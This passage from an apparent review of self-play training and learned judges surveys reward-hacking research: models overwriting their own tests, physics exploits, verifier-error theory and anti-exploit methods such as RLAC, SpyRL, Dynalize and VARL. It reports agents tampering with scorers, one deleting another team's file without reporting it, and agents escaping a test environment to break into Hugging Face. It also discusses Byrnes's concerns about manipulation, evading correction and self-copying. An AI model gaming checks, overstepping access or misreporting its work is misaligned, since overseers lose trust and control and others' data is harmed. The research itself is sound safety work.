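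The Guide is itself a learned judge, so the proposer could learn to exploit it, though there was no sign of this over 200 rounds. But the researchers had already looked for flaws in the theorems from a long trial run and written the Guide's instructions to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can block exploits its designers have seen, but provides less evidence about exploits nobody has noticed. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that keeps learning.

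The solver can also make the proposer's reward useless without either model exploiting it. When the solver was trained with CISPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, its answers quickly lost their variety. It then solved most theorems either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. The proposer stopped learning, and the estimated final solve rate was essentially the same as with no self-play.

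Despite these problems, the full system had solved more of the targets after 6.3 million outputs than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover could solve in four attempts at each. This shows that self-play with a correct checker can take a model well beyond its starting ability, though the smaller model isn't necessarily the better prover, since it had far more attempts.

### Unsolvable levels and regret

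A cruder version of the same problem appeared in earlier work on training agents in simulated worlds. One network designs levels, such as mazes, and another learns to solve them. If the designer earns reward whenever the learner fails, it can wall off the exit. The environment correctly records a failure, but the learner can't learn anything from an unsolvable maze.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a remedy called PAIRED. It trains two learners, a *protagonist* and an *antagonist*, on the same levels. The designer's reward is the *regret*, the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. The illustrative scores below show the difference this makes.

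| Level | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Designer's reward for failures | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

A designer rewarded for failures does best with the impossible level, but one rewarded for regret does best with the hard level, because the antagonist's success is evidence that the protagonist could do better. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the designer has to build more complex ones to keep earning reward. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way learned more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random levels or against a designer rewarded only for their failures.

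The learnability reward handles impossible tasks more simply, because it is zero when every attempt fails. Neither method guarantees that a solvable task is useful. If an antagonist learned to handle long "or" statements before the protagonist did, those statements would have positive regret, and the designer would be rewarded for writing more of them.

### Exploiting a simulator's physics

The environment's rules can also allow behavior that its designers did not intend. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams learned hide-and-seek through self-play in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they were rewarded only for hiding or finding each other. According to *AgentGarten* (2026), which revisits the game with pretrained agents, the hiders began building shelters after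 roughly 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

Some later strategies depended on faults in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to "surf" to a shelter by standing on a box, grabbing it and moving, which carried the box along underneath them. They could then look in from above. Hiders found ways to force ramps out of the play area. The researchers also had to deduct 10 points from agents that strayed outside an 18-metre square.

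The simulator correctly recorded which team won each game, but skill at box surfing doesn't help with moving real boxes. OpenAI's agents found these tricks because self-play gave each team a strong opponent and an enormous number of games to search for an advantage.

### Programs that overwrite their tests

Programming tests, like Absolute Zero's checker, run code the model wrote, and that code may be able to change the tests. The experiments on this kind of tampering used ordinary reinforcement learning on fixed problems, not self-play.

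In a controlled experiment in 2025, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The environment checked each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`. If the solution defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. The prompt included the function's name but didn't mention that a solution could replace it.

Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, about 79 per cent of its answers to new problems passed its own tests but not the real ones. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never did this.

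Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of access and followed their behaviour step by step. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. Both models went through three phases:

- For about 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because they wrote real tests that their own solutions could not pass.
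- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
- They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with statements that printed a message and checked nothing. This worked, and it soon dominated training.

The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. To find out what drove it, the researchers made it easier or harder to earn reward honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama still did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models tamper earlier.

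Self-play could lead to the same problem, because a learnability reward encourages the proposer to set tasks that the solver usually fails. The solver then rarely earns reward honestly, which is the condition that led these models back to cheating. But as with a learned judge, the proposer might also reduce cheating by avoiding tasks on which it always succeeds, unless one trick works on every task. None of these experiments included a proposer, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

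Wu and Tang stress that giving a model write access to its tests is not normal practice, and that removing the access is simpler than any change to training. Running the checker in a separate process, with files the solution cannot alter, closes this loophole but does not help when the tests are incomplete.

### Why some models do not learn to cheat

A model trained against a checker with known faults does not always learn to exploit them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Some exploits are trivial, such as including a particular comment, while others require the program to interfere with the calculation of the expected answer. The researchers tried many kinds of reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Unless told to look for exploits, the models learned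 to use them very slowly, if at all. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

The researchers then trained several models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent, so how often a model cheats depends on more than its ability to find exploits.

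It is still unclear why one Qwen model learned to overwrite its tests within 100 steps while others barely learned to cheat. One difference is that the `run_tests()` trick worked on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's problems required many different tricks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found that this difference can matter a great deal.

Researchers trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the number of checker errors constant. Before training, about 12.8 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong.

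| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Accepted answers that are wrong, after training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update on one affects the others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, rejections on the other 63 make the network less likely to give that answer anywhere. If the checker accepts it on all 64, there are no rejections to make it less likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

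The rise to 16.0 per cent is uncertain, because the ten runs varied widely and the typical run finished slightly below its starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The comparison between shared and isolated errors is more reliable than the exact figures, and it held at every learning rate where training was stable.

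In the simplest version of the theory, training reinforces a wrong answer when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. A trick that works on half of the problems would then spread while the model passes 25 per cent of them and recede once it passes 75 per cent. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that cheating takes hold when honest success is rare. The theory also suggests another risk for task-setting self-play, since a proposer that keeps tasks difficult would keep the pass rate low. This risk is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues used fixed problems and their network did not fully meet the theory's assumptions.

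This result can help decide which of the checker's faults to fix. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to final accuracies that differed by as much as 38 points. The better repair removed the mistakes that the model already tended to repeat across problems.

### Why the training record cannot reveal the problem

When the reward rises, it can be impossible to tell from the training data whether the model has learned to cheat. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show why in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score.) They consider a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

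Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted answers that are hacks. The average reward is *p*, but the share of answers that are really correct is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward improves and the share of correct answers falls from 0.40 to 0.36. In general, correctness falls whenever

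$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate at which hacks replace correct answers, and the right side is the rate at which correct answers increase because the checker accepts more answers overall.

Moya and colleagues also derive the condition under which *q* grows:

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

Each *s* is the change to the model's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of answers. The groups are hacks (*H*), correct answers (*G*) and answers that the checker rejects (*N*). The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes the model prefer hacks over correct answers. For example, learning to write code that runs without errors might help a model with real solutions but help it even more with fake tests. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so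 hacks that are already common tend to become more common unless the first term is negative enough to offset it.

Suppose the same model is trained with the same checker in two cases, but every accepted answer is right in one case and some are wrong in the other. The checker gives the same marks in both, so the model receives the same updates and produces the same answers. A monitor that has only the training record must therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases, however much data it collects.

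People can still detect hacking, but the theorem shows that they need information beyond the checker's marks. For example, a person who reads a solution and notices that it replaces the tests is using knowledge of what a solution should look like. Moya and colleagues get such information from *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct. Their method adds a correction to each update that makes the audited hacks less probable without changing the rate at which acceptance rises.

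One test gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, the task of replacing digits according to a rule. The checker compared only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

| Training | Correct answers on new problems |
|---|---|
| No audits (the checker accepted 99.4%) | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
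| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

The researchers designed the task to invite hacking and first trained the model on examples of which 30 per cent were hacks, so the 2.2 per cent is not typical. The partial auditing result is more encouraging, because it means a designer may not need to check everything. In self-play, though, new kinds of task could bring new kinds of hack that audits of old tasks might not cover. The theory does not address this because it assumes a fixed set of problems.

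### Cheating by current models

Larger, more recent models also exploit faulty checks, but how often they do so varies greatly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that includes a test for reward hacking. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It checks whether agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

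OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test, gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

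None of this is evidence about self-play, because the tracker tests finished models and its results do not show whether self-play, other training or the wording of the tasks led them to cheat. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, questions whether such behaviour should be called reward hacking. Writing about an earlier OpenAI model in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, he points out that a model in use receives no reward, so it has none to hack. The model may have learned to cheat because cheating earned reward during training, but its cheating after training does not prove that.

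The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how well the testers detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses a language model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the resulting figures as minimum estimates because the search can miss cases.

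The most useful finding for self-play is how widely exploitation rates vary. A designer cannot assume that a capable model will exploit every fault in a checker, or that it will exploit none. Because a solver in self-play attempts an enormous number of tasks, even a low rate gives it many chances to find a trick that training then reinforces.

### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

Even if the checker is complete, nobody can tamper with it and the proposer sets only useful tasks, the system could still learn to pursue the wrong thing. Byrnes argues this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton. They had suggested that an agent's reward could combine measurements of the world according to what its user wants.

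Under that proposal, an agent helping a user with fitness might have a reward that depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that the agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A better tracker would prevent that, but the agent could also force the user to exercise constantly. More reliable feedback would not prevent this, because the measurements would already be accurate and the fault is in what the designer chose to reward.

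To address this, Silver and Sutton would let the user's reactions adjust the reward. If the user becomes unhappy, the system changes how it combines the measurements. Silver has argued that an agent whose overall goal is to support human well-being would notice people's distress and change course before it did great harm. Byrnes replies that the user's reactions then become one more measurement, which the agent can raise by pressuring or manipulating the user. He adds that if every available combination of measurements rewards dangerous behaviour, choosing among them more cleverly does not solve the problem.

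A stronger version of the answer is that an agent learns gradually, and early in training it is too weak to coerce or deceive anyone successfully. Its clumsy attempts would earn disapproval, so it might learn to avoid such behaviour before it became capable of it. Byrnes accepts that training an agent, looking for problems and correcting them works today, and he expects it to keep working for some time. He worries about later agents that can anticipate a correction and plan around it. Early disapproval could teach an agent either not to manipulate people or only not to get caught, and its behaviour would look the same in either case until it had a chance to get away with manipulation.

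He also describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward. These agents choose between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, as AlphaZero did when it estimated who would win. The estimate is reliable only in situations like those the agent has experienced. In Go, a bad estimate leads to a lost game, and the loss then corrects the estimate. If a plan involves copying the agent to another computer or editing the reward itself, the correction may come too late. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere.

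Byrnes's argument is theoretical, and the available evidence doesn't require others to share his confidence in it. It also applies less directly to current language models than to the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. He thinks today's models get most of their behaviour from human writing, so a model's apparent kindness is real, if limited, evidence of how it will act. Absolute Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play both start from such models and train them on narrow tasks in Python or Lean. How far the objection applies to their successors depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning instead of human text, and on how much freedom it has to act in the world.

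One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results, so that an agent has little reason to gather resources or resist correction. Byrnes grants that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that makes learning from experience attractive to Silver and Sutton.

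## Ways to keep a learned judge in the loop

When self-play needs a learned judge, as it does for story writing or counselling, designers have to limit what the policy can gain by exploiting the judge's errors. The quality score in Language Self-Play and the Guide in Self-Guided Self-Play were attempts at this, but both relied on a frozen model's ratings. Other methods tie the judge to an outside fact or keep updating it as the policy changes.

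### Checking one doubtful claim at a time

A short biography can contain 30 factual claims, and checking them all takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to choose which claim to check. A generator writes the biography, the critic picks one claim that is probably wrong, and an external validator compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; if it is right, the rewards are swapped.

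One check can stand in for all of them because an answer meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_g}\;\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

where the generator π_g writes answer *a* to instruction *s*, the critic π_c picks requirement *c*, and *R* is 1 if the answer meets it. With a perfect critic, this is equivalent to checking everything. A real critic misses some errors, and the generator can still earn reward for an answer that contains them.

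The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and tested it on 50 people who were not in the training set.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

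The critic has to keep learning. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the generator got a slightly higher share of its facts right with a frozen critic than with a trained one (0.825 against 0.817), but only because it wrote less. Its biographies had 17.8 correct facts on average with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. By the end, about 81 per cent of the facts the frozen critic doubted were right, compared with about 82 per cent of all the facts, so it was doing no better than picking at random. Only about 60 per cent of the facts the trained critic doubted were right, so it was still finding real errors.

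In a programming version, the critic writes test cases. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent with a frozen critic, but stayed above 39 per cent with a trained one.

The method also depends on an accurate validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. A validator that looks up facts also cannot detect whether an accurate biography is dull or omits important information.

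*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to marking schemes. A program checks any criterion with a definite answer, such as whether a response gives the right time, and a language model judges only the rest. This leaves the policy fewer criteria to exploit, but the ones left to the language model may be those that matter most.

### Turning an open task into a game with a known answer

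Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, adapt the party game "Who Is the Spy?". In their system, SpyRL, five players summarise the same report, but one, the spy, gets a copy with a fifth of the text masked. Each player then reads all five summaries and votes on which one the spy wrote. The environment chose the spy, so it can score every vote correctly. The researchers hope missing information makes a summary worse, so that players avoid suspicion by writing well.

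A voter earns 1 for identifying the spy. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta\,(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}\,(m_{\text{spy}}-\bar m)-\lambda\,(m_j-\bar m)$$

Here *m* is the number of votes a player gets, *m̄* is the average for the four ordinary players, and β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose β and λ are both 1, the spy gets three votes, and two ordinary players get one each. The average is then 0.5 and the spy's reward is −2.5. An ordinary player with no votes earns 1.125, and one with a single vote earns 0.125.

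The paper describes this reward as needing no learned reward model or external judge, which is true for the voters. The writers' rewards, however, depend on the judgments of learned voters, and a comment in the paper's pseudocode calls these rewards "non-verifiable". The voters learn to spot missing information, which only partly overlaps with poor quality. For example, a player might avoid suspicion by cramming in details from every part of the report.

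In 100 games each of summarising and story writing, players who received more votes tended to produce work that GPT-4o ranked lower. But the story game may have been easier than intended. The main text says that the spy saw a prompt with 20 per cent masked, while the published instructions for players say that the spy received no prompt. If the spy had no prompt, voters could often have identified it from the topic of its story.

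The best evidence for SpyRL comes from human readers. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They ranked SpyRL's stories above those of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, 80 per cent of the time on one set of prompts and 85 per cent on another. SpyRL also did about as well as a model trained on GPT-4o's grades, winning 48.9 and 48.2 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o judged these comparisons too, which may have favoured the model it had helped to train.

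Wang and colleagues tested the parts of SpyRL on mathematics, where players write and solve a problem based on a text.

| Version | Accuracy on Math500 after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 68.2% |
| Only the voters learn | 69.2% |
| No spy | 71.6% |
| Only the writers learn | 72.3% |
| Full system | 79.5% |

Accuracy stopped improving after about 60 rounds when the voters were frozen, much as RLAC's generator learned to evade a frozen critic. Without a spy, the players still compared one another's work, but no vote had a right answer. The difference between 71.6 and 79.5 per cent therefore suggests that peer review works much better when the vote has a known answer.

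The game needs careful design. Removing a correction for the spy's handicap lowered the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 50.4 to 37.5, below the starting model's 41.4. Skills did not always carry over between games. After training on mathematics, the model lost to its starting version at creative writing, with a win rate of 40.9 per cent.

### Writing new penalties during training

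Dynalize, a method Baldo and colleagues developed for counselling and creative writing, keeps the reward model fixed but adds penalties as the policy finds weaknesses in it. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores, looks for suspicious patterns in the answers that training is reinforcing, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 points from the answer's reward. If the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 1.8, but the first has a penalised pattern, its reward falls to 1.5 and training favours the second.

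Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An occasional "Okay" does no harm, so a judge that sees one reply at a time has little basis for marking it down. The penalty writer can detect the pattern because it reads many replies together.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
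|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

For counselling, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so it might have preferred replies that obeyed its own rules. But the advantage was about as large when a different model, Kimi K3, was the judge (4.05 against 3.59). The researchers do not report ratings by patients or clinicians.

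Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons favouring replies without the penalised habits to the original 30,000, then trained a new policy against the repaired model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.5 and 78.6 per cent, so accuracy did not indicate how easily a policy could exploit them.

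The penalties, by contrast, can address new exploits, but only after the policy has started to use them and only if whoever writes the penalties recognises the exploits as a problem.

### Learning what honest work looks like

Another way is to compare the policy's answers with examples of good work. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of demonstrations rather than from the policy. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes. In their method, VARL, the reward is this probability multiplied by the result of an automatic test (1 or 0).

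The researchers tried VARL on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed test. The model returned a solution file and a test file, and could pass by editing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, 10 per cent of which cheated in this way. Training on the test alone led to cheating in over 96 per cent of answers at every strength of KL penalty the researchers tried. With VARL, the model cheated in 1 per cent of answers, and its real accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as high as with a test it could not edit.

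In the experiment, multiplying the two scores worked much better on this puzzle than adding them. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.05 to a cheating answer that passes the test and 0.5 to an honest one. If the scores are multiplied, the cheat earns 0.05 and an honest success earns 0.5. If they are added, the cheat earns 1.05, more than twice as much as an honest attempt that fails the test.

Cheating did begin to spread around step 30, then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once it became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the policy's work. Their formula for an ideal discriminator supports this explanation:

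$$D^{*}=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}$$

where ρ is how common a feature is in the demonstrations and π is how common it is in the policy's passing answers. If 10 per cent of demonstrations and half of the policy's answers edit the test, an edited answer scores 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and an unedited one scores 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. If both rates are 10 per cent, all answers score 0.5 and the pressure against cheating disappears. In theory, then, VARL tolerates as much cheating as the demonstrations contain, although the observed rate was lower.

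The discriminator can also learn the wrong difference. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better, but then the designer has to decide which features matter. The method also needs demonstrations of human quality, which limits it in the same way as SPIN.

### Training the judge where answers are known

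A judge might learn to assess open-ended work by practising on tasks with known answers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used this idea to train its Kimi K2 model. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic, a version of K2, that compares pairs of the policy's answers to open-ended requests. As training continues, the critic also learns from the policy's answers to tasks that a program can check. These checks keep its judgement up to date, at least on those tasks.

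It is less clear whether this improves the critic's judgement of other work. Practice on mathematics might make it better at noticing contradictions in an essay, but could not correct a bias towards flattery. Moonshot therefore wrote rules against known exploits, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot acknowledges in its report that these rules may also favour confident answers where caution would be better, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on blind user votes. This is good evidence for the model as a whole, but it does not isolate the critic's contribution.

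Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are an intermediate case, since experts can usually agree on whether they are right, but no program can check them directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs, so it could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invented the flaws it reported.

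To close it, the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. Because the verifier was trained to raise that same score, some of the increase could be reward hacking.

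The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. The total is 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment, 0.24 for a wrong proof if the assessment describes its faults accurately, and 0 for a wrong proof that the model rates as perfect.

As the proofs became harder to check, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the reported faults. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labels. A proof counts as correct if no analysis finds a real fault, so a proof with an error that the verifier always misses would enter its training data as correct and make the verifier even more likely to miss such errors.

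There is good evidence that this had not gone badly wrong by the end of training. Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. But mathematics may be an unusually favourable case because a reported fault in a proof, unlike a claim that a story lacks warmth, is often easier to confirm than to find.

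Later systems have extended this approach in different directions:

- *AudioRSI* (2026) has a model compare its own reasoning about audio recordings, and adds the result to a reward for the correct answer. The two parts have equal weight, so if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer whose reasoning wins every comparison earns as much as a correct one whose reasoning loses them all.
- *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests a reward that depends on whether a critic's advice improves the answer. The judge sees the answer before and after revision but not the advice, so a critic cannot win just by sounding persuasive. The judge is still a learned model.
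- EvoRubrics, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, trains the model that writes the marking criteria together with the policy. The criteria can then keep up with the policy, but they also become something that training can change.

### Ranking answers instead of grading them

Kimi K2's critic and AudioRSI both compare answers instead of giving each one a mark. In AudioRSI, an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the other *K* − 1 answers in its group, with a tie counting as half a win:

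$$R(y_k)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(y_k,y_j)$$

Rewarding answers by their rank instead of the judge's raw scores limits the damage from extreme errors. Suppose a judge gives four answers scores of 6, 7, 8 and, by mistake, 1,000. The average is 255.25, so training discourages the answer that scored 8 along with the weaker ones. If the rewards are based on rank, they become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The mistaken answer still gets the highest reward, but the answer that scored 8 is now above the average of 0.5.

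Comparisons can be more informative if each one covers a single criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calculates that when a judge weighs *K* equally important criteria in one verdict, the verdict provides about 1/*K*² as much information about each criterion as a separate comparison would. With five criteria, that is 1/25. But covering all five separately takes five comparisons, so for the same number of comparisons, separate ones provide about five times as much information about each criterion.

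Ranking does not remove a bias that affects the order. If a judge prefers longer answers, it will rank the longest first, just as it would have given it the highest score. Ranking can also make hacking harder to notice because the average reward never changes, as when a program plays itself.

The evidence from self-play is indirect. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model trained only on the order of its grades and improved for two rounds. SpyRL's players gained little from judging one another without a spy. Damani and colleagues' story experiment was not self-play, but it shows that comparisons alone do not keep a policy close to good human writing. They trained a model using only a judge that compared its stories with human ones. The model's win rate rose, even under a different, stronger judge, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of human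 stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories much more varied and reduced the win rate only slightly.

### Can correction keep up with exploitation?

All these methods leave some of the scoring to a learned model. They differ in what the policy cannot influence.

| Method | Outside the policy's influence | Still open to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC | The validator's verdict on a named fact | Errors the critic misses, and qualities nobody can look up |
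| SpyRL | Who the spy is | The voters' idea of what looks suspicious |
| Dynalize | The models that score answers and write penalties | Habits that those models like or fail to notice |
| VARL | The demonstrations | Features the discriminator does not see |
| Kimi K2's critic | Results on checkable tasks | Its judgement of everything else |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The experts' original scores | Labels the system makes for itself |
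| Ranking alone | Nothing further | Any bias that changes the order |

One view is that a learned judge can only delay hacking. Baldo and colleagues' results are strong evidence for this, since retraining the reward model to fix known exploits led the policy to new ones. Even with Dynalize, the counselling score fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at the final step. Skalse and colleagues' theorem also implies that a learned judge will almost certainly remain hackable even after many repairs.

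The opposing view is that an imperfect judge is good enough if its designers can correct it faster than the policy exploits it. A hackable reward does harm only if training finds the hack and reinforces it for long enough. VARL's discriminator quickly reversed an outbreak of cheating, and RLAC's critic kept finding errors because it trained alongside the generator. Delaying the hack can also be enough, since training has to stop at some point.

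A system that checks small samples can be slow to respond to rare problems. Dynalize's penalty writer is given two answers to each of 16 prompts and must find a habit under at least two prompts before adding a penalty. If the habit appears independently in 1 per cent of answers, a sample meets that condition only about 4 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 47 per cent if the habit appears in 5 per cent of answers, and to 84 per cent if it appears in 10 per cent. Dynalize will therefore usually act only once a habit is fairly common, and a rare but dangerous one, such as occasionally giving a patient harmful advice, could go undetected for a long time. Larger samples would help catch such habits sooner.

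Fast correction doesn't help, however, if the corrector shares the judge's mistakes. RLAC and SpyRL have an advantage over Dynalize here because they can check the learned model against Wikipedia and the spy's identity, respectively. But these checks cover only facts and missing information, while Dynalize can address any fault its penalty writer can describe.

The experiments are too short to settle the disagreement. Dynalize ran for 200 steps and SpyRL for 100, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero under rule-based rewards. A longer test would need regular ratings from people who had no part in the training, because another language model might miss the same exploits that the judge misses.
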